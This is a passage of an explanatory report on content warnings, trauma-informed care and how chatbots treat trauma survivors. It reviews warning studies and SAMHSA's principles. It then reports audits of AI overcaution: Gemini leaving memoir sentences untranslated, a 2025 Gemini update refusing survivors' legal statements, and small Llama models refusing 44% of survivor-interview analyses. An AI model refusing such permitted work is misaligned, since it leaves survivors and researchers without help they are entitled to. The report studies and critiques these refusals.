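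A chatbot can also make softening visible and reversible. People can see that a picture is blurred, and participants in the comment study could see which expressions had changed, but a softened paragraph looks like any other. After giving the findings, the chatbot could add, "I've left out the detailed descriptions of the injuries, which are in chapter four. I can summarize them if you want." The user then knows what is missing and can ask for it. This is similar to the option Das and colleagues tested, where people kept their accuracy when they could remove the blur themselves.

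## What people believe about warnings and what a warning signals

Experiments have found little benefit from content warnings, but most people surveyed about them want them. Hillman (2026), in *Are students still ‘woke’?*, reports that 88% of 1,012 British undergraduates supported trigger warnings in November 2025, up from 86% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. Warnings are popular outside universities too. In the American survey behind Boston University's *Large, bipartisan majorities oppose government censorship of talk show hosts, media companies*, 67% agreed that the government should require television companies to issue content warnings and 13% disagreed, although the question was about indecent or offensive programs.

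### Why surveys disagree

*Sending Signals* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates of student support for warnings that range from about 20% to over 80%. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how researchers asked the question.

The 20% figure comes from Burch, Batchelor and colleagues (2018), in *Microaggression, Anxiety, Trigger Warnings, Emotional Reasoning, Mental Filtering, and Intellectual Homogeneity*. They asked 188 students at two universities about ideas from "The Coddling of the American Mind", a magazine article that criticizes campuses for protecting students too much. That framing may well have lowered support. The British survey framed warnings favorably, with a question about whether lecturers should give them "so that those who wish to leave can do so". Pratt and colleagues found 88.6% support, but they defined a warning in their question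 as something that allows people to prepare for distress or avoid it, which gives students who accept that definition little reason to say no.

Measured support also depends on which answers a survey offers. *They Were There for People Who Needed Them* (Cares, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey of 259 medical students in which 31% supported warnings in medical school, 30% opposed them and 39% said "maybe". A yes-or-no question would have forced that last group to pick a side. Headline figures can also hide how strong the support is. Only 34% of British students in 2022 thought lecturers should always use warnings, according to Times Higher Education's *More students back firing lecturers who teach offensive material*, so most of the 86% who supported warnings that year wanted them only some of the time.

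Support also depends on the topic. Boysen, Prieto and colleagues (2018), in *Trigger Warnings in Psychology Classes*, surveyed 751 American psychology students, of whom 59% viewed warnings favorably. About 69% thought a warning was necessary before a class on sexual assault, but only 24% thought so for the topic of social class. Most did not want to be excused from difficult material. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.6 to the statement that psychology students should expect disturbing content, and 2.4 to the idea that upset students should get something else to study.

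### What survivors want

The evidence is mixed on whether trauma survivors want warnings more than other people do. Cares and colleagues surveyed 152 students at the end of an American course on crime victims whose professor had given warnings throughout. Students who had experienced violence were no more supportive of warnings than the others, though the sample could have missed a small difference. Women were more supportive than men. Many students wanted warnings for other people's sake, and 29 of the 142 who wrote comments said that warnings could help classmates.

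Bruce and Stasik-O'Brien (2023), in *Trauma Centrality Moderates the Relationship Between PTSD Symptoms and Trigger Warning Receptivity*, studied 161 students, all of whom had been through a trauma. Those with the most severe PTSD symptoms were the most receptive to warnings. Students who saw the trauma as central to their identity also favored warnings, even if they had few symptoms.

The larger sample in Pratt's study gives only weak evidence that support for warnings depends more on the effects of a trauma than on whether someone has had one. Support for warnings had almost no correlation with trauma history (0.02) and a very small one with PTSD symptoms (0.09). It correlated much more strongly with the belief that words can do lasting harm (0.43).

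The link with trauma centrality complicates the case for warnings, because a warning may reinforce the belief that trauma is central to who they are in the very survivors who most want one. But the link may also exist simply because people whose trauma still shapes their lives have more reason to think about what they read.

Few studies ask survivors directly about warnings. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Boyle, McCarry and House, 2025) reports on focus groups with 42 staff and student survivors of gender-based violence at British universities, and argues for sharing responsibility more widely. *Fewer Views If They Have TW* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is less informative here because the 15 American social media users interviewed were not selected as survivors. They viewed warnings positively but had a limited understanding of them.

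The experiments have also mostly left out young people. La Sala and colleagues, who work on preventing youth suicide, write that many young people have told them they find warnings helpful and want them before content about self-harm or suicide. They call this evidence anecdotal and acknowledge that it conflicts with the meta-analysis. They also think that how people share distressing information matters more than whether it has a warning, and worry that warnings could become a formality.

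PTSD UK, a charity for people with the disorder, avoids broad trigger warnings on its website. It argues that labeling an article about sexual assault but not one about a road accident would suggest that the trauma of the accident matters less. Almost anything can be a trigger, so it also doesn't want to imply that it can predict them. But it does flag self-harm and suicide so that readers can make an informed decision.

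### What students expect a warning to do

People might want warnings because they wrongly believe that warnings reduce distress. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, tested this by asking German students about the same four outcomes as the meta-analysis. They recruited 205 students and excluded seven who already knew about the meta-analysis. Of the rest, 83% wanted warnings before upsetting material, but 49% thought warnings should be compulsory. Women and students on the political left viewed warnings more favorably.

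The table shows the share of students who expected each effect on themselves and on others, next to the pooled experimental result.

| Expected effect of a warning | On themselves | On others | Experimental finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder reaction to the material | 31% | 42% | No meaningful change in distress (d = 0.02) |
| Avoiding the material | 48% | 71% | Little or no change on average (d = 0.06) |
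| More negative feelings beforehand | 60% | 73% | An increase in anxiety (d = 0.43) |
| Better comprehension | 44% | 47% | No clear improvement (d = 0.06) |

Students correctly predicted how warnings affect anxiety but overestimated how much they help comprehension. They also seem to have overestimated how often they, and especially other people, would avoid distressing material. In *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, more than 96% of 355 American students read a passage about physical and sexual assault even though they could have chosen a harmless one.

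The students' beliefs about distress were more accurate than the table suggests. While 31% expected a warning to soften their own reaction, 37% expected it to make the reaction worse. The average prediction was almost exactly zero, like the average effect in the experiments. Some students may still be right about themselves. To test this, researchers would have to record each person's prediction, randomly assign the warnings, and check whether the people who expected to benefit did.

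A mistaken belief that warnings are protective can't explain most of the support for them. More than four in five students wanted warnings, but fewer than a third expected one to make them feel less upset. Concern for others explains some of the difference, and wanting a choice may also contribute.

### Whether a warning shows that a teacher cares

Some teachers defend warnings as a sign of care and respect, whatever their effect on distress. Ohio State University's teaching guidance, for example, recommends content notes to create a welcoming learning environment. Critics call such notices "virtue signaling", or a display of political loyalty. Pratt and colleagues tested both claims by asking students what they thought of instructors who gave a warning.

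They recruited 738 American undergraduates online in the fall of 2024, with roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each student watched two short videos of an instructor lecturing on PTSD. The researchers randomly assigned what the instructor said first:

- The trigger warning told students that the lecture would discuss trauma such as sexual violence, and that this might distress some people, particularly those with a history of trauma.
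- The safe-space statement called the classroom a safe space, invited students to "feel free to disengage as necessary" and told them to put their emotional safety first.
- Some instructors gave the warning and then the statement.
- The others gave only a bland introduction.

Students then rated the instructor and imagined being in the class. The table gives each effect's size and Bayes factor. Pratt and colleagues treated Bayes factors above 3 as evidence of an effect, those below a third as evidence against one, and those in between as inconclusive.

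| Rating | Warning: d | Warning: Bayes factor | Safe-space statement: d | Safe-space statement: Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor's trustworthiness | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.19 (higher) | 813 |
| Instructor's concern for students | 0.13 | 2.33 | 0.41 (higher) | 839 billion |
| How liberal the instructor seemed | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.20 (higher) | 242 |
| How left-wing authoritarian the instructor seemed | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.12 (higher) | 8.8 |
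| Psychological safety | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.23 (higher) | 8,993 |
| Reluctance to discuss controversial topics | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 (lower) | 182 |

Psychological safety means feeling able to speak up or make a mistake without being punished. Left-wing authoritarianism includes support for suppressing opposing views. Students who heard the safe-space statement thought the instructor was more supportive of censorship in particular (d = 0.14, Bayes factor 109).

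The warning had no demonstrable overall effect on any rating. For most ratings, including psychological safety, the data favored no effect. The data were inconclusive for concern, the rating closest to the claim that warnings show care, so a small benefit there is possible. It would be much smaller than the effect of the safe-space statement. A randomly chosen student who heard that statement would rate the instructor as more caring than a randomly chosen student who did not hear it about 61% of the time.

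When the instructor gave both the warning and the statement, the warning also weakened the statement's effect on trust, concern and psychological safety. Pratt and colleagues suggest that students who felt the warning didn't apply to them stopped listening. The warning always came first, so the weaker effect may depend on that order.

Students who strongly opposed censorship saw an instructor who gave a warning as more authoritarian. Women rated such instructors as more benevolent and men rated them as less benevolent, but the researchers advise caution about this gender difference because they made many comparisons.

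Neither notice affected the 329 students who reported a trauma differently from the others, and among the 329, the severity of PTSD symptoms made no difference either. Of these students, 71 gave sexual assault as the event, and 144 said that the lecture reminded them of what had happened to them. These results count against the idea that survivors see a warning as a special sign of respect. They also mean that students who had experienced a trauma benefited from the safe-space statement too.

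The experiment can't show which part of that statement caused its effects. The statement combined a political label, permission to disengage and an expression of concern, while the warning only described the content and predicted distress. Permission to disengage may have made students feel safer, and the words "safe space" may have made the instructor seem partisan. Pratt and colleagues propose a version without the label but have not tested it. The effects might also fade over a semester, as students get to know the instructor in other ways.

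### What a preference can justify

People can have a good reason for wanting something even if it has no measurable health benefit. The German students mostly expected warnings to make them anxious and wanted them anyway, so telling them about the anxiety probably wouldn't change many minds. Telling them that warnings don't improve comprehension might change more, but the study can't show whether it would, because it excluded the few students who knew the evidence.

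A preference for warnings matters most when it is about the person's own reading. Someone who asks for a warning before descriptions of assault knows something about themselves that average results can't disprove, and a chatbot can easily provide the warning. Wanting warnings for other people involves a prediction about them, and the students in these surveys tended to expect larger effects on others than on themselves.

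The popularity of warnings is a weaker argument for warning everyone by default, because the surveys mostly asked about lectures, where students can't control what comes next, and many supporters wanted warnings only for certain topics. Their popularity does not support softening or withholding an answer, since most of Boysen's students opposed replacing disturbing material. Ofcom's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* (2026), which drew on 75 British internet users, found similar reservations among adults on social media. Participants often preferred a cover they could choose to open over a filter that removed the content, although some admitted that the cover might tempt them to look.

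### From a teacher to a chatbot

A teacher's warning could signal care because the teacher chose to give it to a particular class. If a chatbot adds the same line whenever a reply mentions rape, users can't infer anything from it about the chatbot's attitude toward them, and they may assume that the company wants to protect itself. But even human instructors gained little or nothing from the warning in Pratt's experiment, so a teacher's warning may not signal much care either.

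The safe-space statement is more promising, but some of its benefits apply only in a classroom, where students may worry about a lower grade or an instructor's dislike. A chatbot user has no grade to worry about and can already stop at any time, so permission to leave adds little. But users may not realize that they can ask for an outline without the details or return to a subject later. A chatbot could tell them this plainly without using the phrase "safe space", which made instructors seem politically biased and might do the same for a chatbot. No one has tested whether this would make survivors feel safer, but it would be fairly easy to do so by adapting Pratt's design to chatbot conversations.

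## Trauma-informed care: its principles and the evidence for them

A chatbot that tells users they can stop or ask for less detail gives them some control over the conversation. Trauma-informed care applies the same idea to whole services. Hospitals, shelters and schools use it to avoid frightening or overpowering people who have lived through violence, including the many whose history staff never learn. This makes it attractive to chatbot developers, who rarely know a user's history either. But there is little reliable evidence that the approach improves health.

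### Where the approach came from

In 1994 the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) held a conference where women who had survived trauma described how ordinary hospital practices brought back memories of abuse. According to NRCDV, an American domestic violence resource center, Maxine Harris and Roger Fallot coined the term "trauma-informed services" in their 2001 book, *Using Trauma Theory to Design Service Systems*. They argued that services that ignore trauma can serve survivors badly or even leave them worse off. *Trauma-Informed Design*, an article on redesigning a domestic violence website, repeats their comparison with wheelchair access, in which a building needs a ramp even if the organization inside has nothing to do with disability.

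The most widely used version of trauma-informed care comes from guidance that SAMHSA (2014) wrote with researchers, practitioners and survivors. The guidance defines trauma more broadly than DSM-5 does, as events or circumstances that a person experiences as harmful or life-threatening and that have lasting adverse effects. This can include a bitter divorce, but because the effects must last, it may exclude an assault from which the victim soon recovers.

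### Four commitments and six principles

SAMHSA asks organizations to make four commitments, the "four R's". Everyone in the organization should *realize* how common trauma is and how it can affect behavior, so that a receptionist, for example, doesn't assume a woman who keeps missing her cervical screening is careless. Staff should *recognize* possible signs, such as a patient who goes silent when the door closes. The organization should *respond* by changing its routines, perhaps by asking every patient whether they want someone with them. It should also *resist re-traumatization* by not repeating features of the original harm. SAMHSA's examples of what to avoid include physically restraining a survivor of sexual abuse and shutting a neglected child in a seclusion room.

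The guidance also sets out six principles. The table gives an example of how a clinic might apply each one.

| Principle | Meaning | Example in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | People feel physically and psychologically safe, by their own definition | A nurse asks where the patient would like to sit and keeps the way to the door clear |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | The organization is open about its decisions and how it works | A doctor explains who will be able to read the notes |
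| Peer support | Survivors use their own experience to help each other | A patient who dreads an examination can talk to another survivor who has had one |
| Collaboration and mutuality | Staff share power and decisions with patients | Doctor and patient decide together whether to do the examination today |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | Staff build on people's strengths and support their decisions | A gynecologist explains an invasive procedure step by step and stops when asked |
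| Cultural, historical and gender issues | Staff look past stereotypes and adapt to people's backgrounds | The clinic offers a professional interpreter so that a patient doesn't have to speak through a relative |

SAMHSA compares its approach to "universal precautions" in infection control. Nurses wear gloves when handling anyone's blood because they can't tell by looking who has an infection. Similarly, a trauma-informed clinic treats every patient as a possible survivor. The American Academy of Family Physicians states that patients don't have to disclose a trauma history to receive this kind of care. A clinic may still ask, since SAMHSA calls trauma screening an essential part of the work, but a patient who says nothing should get the same consideration.

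Trauma-informed care is not a treatment for PTSD. Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler (2025), in *Trauma-Informed Care*, quote Harris and Fallot's statement that such services "are not designed to treat symptoms or syndromes". For example, a dentist can explain each step and agree on a hand signal for "stop", but treating the patient's nightmares requires a therapist. SAMHSA expects organizations to offer treatment or refer people to someone who does.

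### Whether it helps patients and staff

Services have adopted trauma-informed care much faster than researchers have tested it. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues summarize a 2025 systematic review that their group did for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The review found 12 eligible studies from the United States, Canada and Switzerland, in settings that included psychiatric hospitals, primary care and child welfare services. Most of the programs included staff training, which ranged from one two-hour session to a series of sessions over a year.

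The reviewers looked at outcomes such as retraumatization, quality of life and waiting times, and at possible harms such as more aggression from patients. They rated all 12 studies at high risk of bias and found the programs too different to combine. For every outcome, they judged the evidence insufficient to tell whether the approach helps, harms or makes no difference.

*Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* (2025), a meta-analysis of 13 randomized trials, is far more favorable and recommends widespread adoption. It found an average effect of 0.72 standard deviations for programs aimed at service providers and 1.03 for those aimed at service users. An effect of 1.03 means that a randomly chosen participant would do better than a randomly chosen nonparticipant about 77% of the time.

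The two reviews may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. The meta-analysis reports improvements in knowledge, skills and awareness as well as in mental health. A course on trauma will probably improve a nurse's knowledge of it, but may not make her patients feel any safer.

The effect on service users is harder to explain. It is about two-thirds the size of the effect that Sanson and colleagues cited for psychological therapy for PTSD, which would be surprisingly large if clinics had only changed how they greet and inform people. Some of the programs may have taught coping skills or provided therapy directly, in which case the result provides little evidence about the six principles. Even with random assignment, people who know they are in the program may rate themselves more favorably.

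Research on staff training rarely measures effects on patients. Vishwanath, Waliji and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome measurement in trauma-informed care education across healthcare settings*, reviewed 28 studies of training for health workers, most of it lasting about four hours. Twenty relied on questionnaires the researchers had written themselves, usually about the staff's knowledge, confidence or attitudes. Only eight used a validated measure, and none directly measured patient outcomes. *Implementation of a trauma-informed care initiative at FQHCs in Texas*, a recent evaluation of this kind, covers 34 community health centers and reports better organizational self-assessments and an average staff test score of 73.9%.

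Some hospital studies measure more important outcomes, but few are randomized. *Teaching Medical Students and Residents to Practice Trauma-Informed Care* found 49 relevant publications on psychiatric wards, of which one was a randomized trial and eight were opinion articles. One of the more promising projects took place on acute wards in London, where *Trauma-Informed Care on mental health wards* (Nikopaschos, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-harm and the use of restrictive practices both fell significantly. The project combined staff training with resources to help patients manage distress and changes to how teams discussed each case, so the training may not have caused the improvement.

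Some of the principles don't need a clinical trial to justify them. A doctor should ask before touching a patient even if asking doesn't reduce symptoms. But a developer who claims that a trauma-informed chatbot will help survivors recover is making a health claim, and the evidence from clinics doesn't support it.

### A loosely defined term

The evidence is hard to combine partly because people use "trauma-informed care" to mean different things. *A Critical Look At Trauma-Informed Care Among Agencies and Systems* raised this problem in 2016, and it persists. The University of Melbourne's *Understanding trauma-informed care across settings* describes a 2026 review of 288 sources that found no single understanding of the term and proposed its own framework of 10 principles and 28 components. Jørgensen, Scredi and Marcussen (2026), in *Which Theoretical Models or Frameworks Are Used to Understand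 Trauma‐Informed Care*, sorted the theories behind 23 publications into seven groups, from the biology of stress to the management of organizations.

Some models labeled "trauma-informed" hardly involve trauma. Nguyen-Feng and colleagues list four example models. One is a general system in which family doctors and mental health staff share the care of patients, and none of its five core principles mentions trauma. A good result for one "trauma-informed" program may therefore be no evidence that another works.

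In *Does the Wide Reach of the “Trauma-informed” Model Exceed its Narrow Grasp?*, Pisl, te Meerman and colleagues (2025) examined the language of two influential guides, one of them SAMHSA's, and argue that the guides switch between meanings of "trauma". The guides count a wide range of bad experiences to show that trauma is common, but cite research on much more severe events to show that it is serious. The definition also makes part of the argument circular, because if only events with lasting adverse effects count as trauma, then trauma is harmful by definition.

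Pisl and colleagues also point out that much of the advice, such as being open with patients and respecting them as individuals, is ordinary good practice. The guides add a readiness to see trauma behind people's problems. Pisl and colleagues worry that if clinicians encourage patients to explain every difficulty as trauma, some who would otherwise have coped may come to see themselves as damaged. Jones and colleagues raised a similar worry about warnings and trauma centrality.

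Part of this criticism is unfair to SAMHSA. Pisl and colleagues write that the guides present lasting harm as the default response to adversity and ignore the influence of culture. But SAMHSA's guidance acknowledges that many people have no lasting negative effects, and it lists cultural beliefs among the things that shape how a person experiences an event. The critique is also an analysis of wording, so it can't show that the approach has harmed patients. It is still a useful caution for chatbot developers, because a chatbot can be considerate toward a user going through a divorce without telling them they have been traumatized.

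### What the principles imply about warnings

The six principles don't mention content warnings, but transparency and choice are both reasons to tell people what is coming. A patient can't refuse part of an examination if they don't know it will happen. In its guidance, SAMHSA asks how staff keep people fully informed while remembering that someone who is frightened or overwhelmed may struggle to take information in. That difficulty is a reason to keep notices short as well as honest.

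*Does Trauma-Informed Care Have a Place in Audiology?* advises clinicians to ease patients into testing, behave predictably and let patients direct their own care, but it opposes trigger warnings. It also advises clinicians to be careful when discussing possible discomfort, since telling patients they may feel dizzy can help make them dizzy. Its claim that warnings worsen reactions to distressing material is somewhat stronger than the evidence justifies, since the later meta-analysis found almost no effect on distress.

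These two pieces of advice are compatible if the clinician describes the procedure without presenting a bad reaction as certain. The clinician can say, "I'll put some warm air in your ear for about a minute," rather than "This will make you feel sick," which tells patients how to react. Patients still need to know about real risks before they consent, so the clinician might add, "Some people feel dizzy for a short time. Tell me if you do, and we can stop." Similarly, describing content to readers differs from warning them that it will distress them.

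The audiology review also suggests gentler words, such as "tip" instead of "probe". This softens the tone without hiding a fact, because the patient still knows that something will go into their ear.

Some warnings are useful because they tell people what to do. *Trauma-Informed Design* describes a domestic violence website whose safety notice was so long that visitors had to scroll through it. The designer and staff cut it to three points: someone may be monitoring you, use the button to leave quickly, and delete your browser history afterwards. A survivor may have only two minutes alone with a phone, so the notice needs to be readable at a glance. The team also rewrote dense pages for a reading age of 11 to 14, because trauma can make it harder to concentrate.

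### Chatbots and the six principles

Researchers have only recently begun to apply trauma-informed care to chatbots. *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (2026) reviewed 38 papers on 28 mental health chatbots. None of the papers used SAMHSA's framework to design or evaluate a chatbot. Twenty-six used terms from the principles, such as "trust" or "safety", but rarely defined them. Peer support and cultural issues were largely absent.

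The reviewers linked all 38 papers to at least one principle, but they included only papers where they could make such a link. The link may not mean much, because researchers evaluating a health app almost always ask whether people trust it. The review also covers papers only up to 2024, and most of the chatbots were rule-based prototypes, so their designers could check every reply in advance.

Users' own ratings are much more favorable. Lu, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *Trauma-Informed Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, surveyed 606 people recruited through an online work platform, social media and a patient portal. Of these, 92.9% saw their chatbot interaction as trauma-informed, and 84.5% were satisfied with it.

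The 92.9% figure is weak evidence about the chatbots because it records users' impressions, not what the chatbots wrote. Someone who liked a chatbot may well agree that it was trauma-informed without being able to judge whether it was. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using chatbots and so been left out of the sample. The survey also covered many different chatbots and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a chatbot designed around the principles would score higher.

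Lu and colleagues also examined which users were most likely to call their chatbot trauma-informed. Trust was the strongest predictor, and users with higher trust had nearly four times the odds of doing so (odds ratio 3.89). But trust is one of the six principles, so the survey may partly have measured the same opinion twice. If everyone answered, only about 43 people said their chatbot was not trauma-informed, which is a small group for such comparisons.

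Peer support also predicted a favorable answer, with an odds ratio of 1.73. This is surprising, because SAMHSA defines peers as people who have experienced trauma themselves, and a chatbot has not. Some respondents may have meant that the chatbot felt like a friend, which survivors may value but which can also mislead them.

### Chayn's reasons for restraint

*Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) describes two systems built by Chayn, a charity for survivors of gender-based violence. The first, Little Window, was a chatbot launched in 2017 to answer questions and direct people to pages on Chayn's website. Chayn took it offline in April 2020 after reviewing chat logs. Many distressed users thought they were talking to a human, despite notices that they were not.

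The second, Survivor AI, came out in 2025. It uses a language model to help people ask online platforms to remove intimate images shared without their consent, but it is not conversational. The interface sets out each step and shows which parts involve the model. Chayn tries to make it feel warm through calming colors and lets people go at their own pace, but does not give it a personality.

The charity's main concern is that a human-like system could make survivors dependent on it or give them a false sense of safety. Many survivors have already suffered impersonation, harassment or control through technology. Rossi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that warm, empathetic replies can make AI systems less reliable. By contrast, some papers in the 2026 scoping review recommend making mental health chatbots more human-like.

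Chayn's experience is a good reason not to rely on a notice saying "I am an AI". It doesn't show that conversation itself is harmful, because the charity did not compare Little Window with a less chatty version. Jorgensen also helped lead the group that worked with Chayn on its AI principles, so the account is not an outside evaluation. Survivor AI has one narrow task, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has to answer whatever a survivor asks. Chayn's *A framework for building trauma-informed, survivor-centered LLM products* is therefore most useful to other developers as a set of questions to discuss, which is how the charity presents it.

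Ali and Kim (2026) argue in *Trauma-Informed Language as a Safety Standard for AI and Digital Health* that neutral-sounding language can harm survivors of partner violence by minimizing what happened, implying that they were responsible, or leaving out men, immigrants and disabled people. For example, the reply "What led up to the argument?" could suggest to a woman whose husband hit her that she provoked him. They want developers to prevent such replies and treat wording as a safety issue rather than a matter of style.

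This is a proposal, and Ali and Kim call for researchers to develop and test the dictionaries and evaluation criteria it would need. Dictionaries would be riskier than the criteria. A dictionary could catch "she admitted she was raped", which makes the victim sound guilty, but a crude list of upsetting words might also push a chatbot toward euphemisms that hide the facts. Testers would have to read whole replies to distinguish careful wording from euphemism, preferably with survivors' help.

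### One question about a forensic exam

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they were sexually assaulted and asks what a forensic exam involves. This exam, which many hospitals offer, combines medical care with evidence collection.

For safety, the reply can begin with one line such as "If you're badly hurt or still in danger, call emergency services now", and then answer the question. If the attacker might have access to the user's phone, a brief reminder that others may be able to read the conversation would also help.

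To be transparent, the reply should describe the exam plainly. A specially trained nurse or doctor usually asks what happened, checks for injuries and takes swabs, which may include the mouth, genitals or anus. They may photograph injuries and keep clothing as evidence, and can offer medicine to prevent pregnancy and some infections. The reply should mention the genital swabs, even though omitting them would be gentler, because the user might otherwise first learn about them in the exam room. It can add that some people find parts of the exam uncomfortable and that the user can ask for a pause, which is more useful than a warning that the exam may be retraumatizing. The chatbot should also say that it is an AI and that procedures vary by location.

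Explaining the user's choices is as important as explaining the procedure. The user can refuse any part of the exam or stop it at any point. In the United States, adults can generally have the exam for free without reporting the assault to the police. The chatbot should also explain that evidence is easiest to collect in the first few days and that washing can remove some of it, because the user needs to know this to make an informed choice. It can do so without giving orders or causing panic, for example by adding, "If you've already showered, you can still have the exam."

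To collaborate, the chatbot can offer to help find a hospital or write down questions for the nurse, and let the user decide what to do next. It doesn't need to ask for details of the assault to explain the exam. It can't provide peer support, and "I know how you feel" would be untrue, but it can mention survivor organizations and explain that in many places a trained advocate can stay with the user during the exam.

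Attention to culture and gender means not assuming that the user is a woman or that the attacker was a man. The user may want to know that they can ask for an interpreter or an examiner of a particular gender, even if the hospital can't always provide one. An immigrant who is afraid of the authorities may decide whether to go to the hospital based on the sentence about the police.

A reply with all of this could overwhelm someone in shock. The six principles don't set an order, so the developer has to decide what comes first. A sensible order would be the line about urgent help, a few sentences on the exam, the right to refuse or stop, and the time limit, then an offer of more detail. A reply with only a crisis line number would be shorter, but the user still wouldn't know what happens in the exam.

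## Audits and user reports of AI systems refusing or interrupting survivors

Refusal keeps people away from distressing material more completely than a warning or softer wording does. But it doesn't protect a survivor who writes an account of a rape and asks for help turning it into a police statement, because they already know what the account contains.

### Trained refusals and separate filters

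Some refusals come from a language model's training. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, such as instructions for making a weapon, and reward it for declining similar ones. The model then writes the refusal as it writes any other answer. Other refusals come from a filter, a separate program that blocks anything it scores as too risky. It checks the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Developers who build an app on another company's model can often adjust or switch off the filter, but they can't switch off the training.

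According to *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025), the filter for Google's Gemini models rates each message for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each category gets one score for severity and another for probability, which shows how confident the filter is. High scores in a single category are enough to block the message.

Training and filters can both go wrong because an account of harm shares much of its vocabulary with a request to cause it. A witness who repeats a threat in court uses the same words as the person who made it, but isn't threatening anyone. Tekgürler cites research showing that software has great difficulty telling these uses apart. The task is even harder when the software sees one sentence at a time, with no sign of who is speaking or why.

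Tekgürler asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war who spent 11 years in Austria and finished writing in 1724. Gemini left 174 of 755 sentences (23%) untranslated after two attempts at each. It also left 19% of a German edition untranslated, so the rarity of Ottoman Turkish was not the main cause. In one blocked sentence, which the filter rated as highly sexually explicit, the speaker accuses someone of violating a young woman who now fears she is pregnant.

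Another sentence set off all four categories. In it, a captor beats Osman and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop to be shackled. Tekgürler suspects that the filter reacted to *kerhâne*, which meant a workplace in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel today. The filter had blocked the translation, but with it off, Gemini used the context to translate the word correctly as "forge".

Even with the filter off, Gemini did not translate a passage about a sexual encounter with a 15-year-old girl until Tekgürler changed her age to 20. Developers have good reason to forbid sexual content about children. But Gemini also failed to translate a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl says she was sexually assaulted, a statement that a police officer or doctor might urgently need to understand.

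Missing sentences are also easy to overlook, because software that translates a long text may skip a sentence it fails to translate and continue with the next. A bad translation of an asylum seeker's testimony may at least look odd, but a reader who doesn't know the original language may never notice that a sentence describing a rape is missing.

### The Gemini update of May 2025

Apps built for survivors of sexual violence stopped working after Google released a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* gives the account of Jack Darcy, an Australian software developer who was working on VOXHELIX and two related apps. The apps let survivors record what happened and turn it into a structured report for legal use. Darcy told The Register, a technology news site, that the new version refused to process this material and also refused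 to provide general mental health support, which Gemini had previously provided.

Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies were using the apps, and that some clients got stuck in the middle of an intake interview. Darcy also described InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with PTSD or a history of abuse, whose users were now being told that their experiences were too explicit to process.

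The settings help show where the refusals came from. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum that appears to come from the same team, the developer writes that Gemini refused "even with every filter disabled". The app also had its own safety filter, which survivors could turn off. Techzine reports that developers had marked the content as allowed, although it also describes the security settings as "fully enabled", which sounds like the opposite. If the forum post is right, Gemini's adjustable filter did not cause the refusals, and they probably came from the model's training or from a block that developers could not remove, like the one Tekgürler found in an earlier version.

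Another forum user complained that Google had quietly redirected requests for a March version of the model to the May version. An app could therefore start turning survivors away even if its developer changed nothing. Someone else replied that the May version was experimental and not intended for production use. That is a fair criticism of relying on it for interviews with survivors, and the March version was also a preview, but the people interviewed had not agreed to test anything.

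Google confirmed that it knew about the report but gave no explanation, according to Techzine. The title of another developer thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, included the note "Still silence from Google". Most of the evidence in this case comes from the developer, who was negotiating a large contract with Google and published no count of the refusals. The case is good evidence that an update can suddenly cut survivors off, but it doesn't show how many people this affected.

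### How often systems refuse survivors' accounts

Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, tested whether language models could identify the main themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in the Washington area. They gave interview excerpts to two small models from Meta, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 118 experiments with different prompts and ways of dividing the text. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, even though the prompts explained that the purpose was to understand survivors' experiences.

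When the models refused, the reason they gave most often was the violence in the men's accounts, which they often called too graphic. They also often refused to discuss sex and race, two of the subjects the interviews were meant to explore. They almost always refused when an account included a racial slur, even if the speaker was not using it as an insult. For some of the men, the models ignored up to 65% of what they had described.

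Experiments with more refusals produced themes that matched the human researchers' about as well as those with fewer, so someone who checked only the finished lists of themes could easily have missed how much testimony was gone.

The 44% figure is not a refusal rate for chatbots in general. Refusal rates varied widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and both models date from 2024 and are tiny by current standards. The researchers chose these models partly because they could run them on university servers and keep the interviews private. The result still matters because a survivors' charity with little money might choose a small model for the same reasons.

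Filters sometimes block less than this. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three filters on 258 counseling transcripts. OpenAI's filter flagged 2% of the material, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Therapists give a lot of advice, so the filter was mostly flagging ordinary counseling rather than descriptions of violence.

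The filters failed mainly by missing harmful replies. Of the therapist responses that the researchers labeled toxic or inappropriate, OpenAI's filter caught 9%, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. These low rates are consistent with the memoir result, because most counseling sessions contain less violence than a war memoir, and a whole conversation provides more context than a single sentence. But they mean that making filters less sensitive to all content could expose survivors to more bad advice. A better filter would have to distinguish a client describing abuse from a counselor being abusive.

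### Suicide disclosures and newer models

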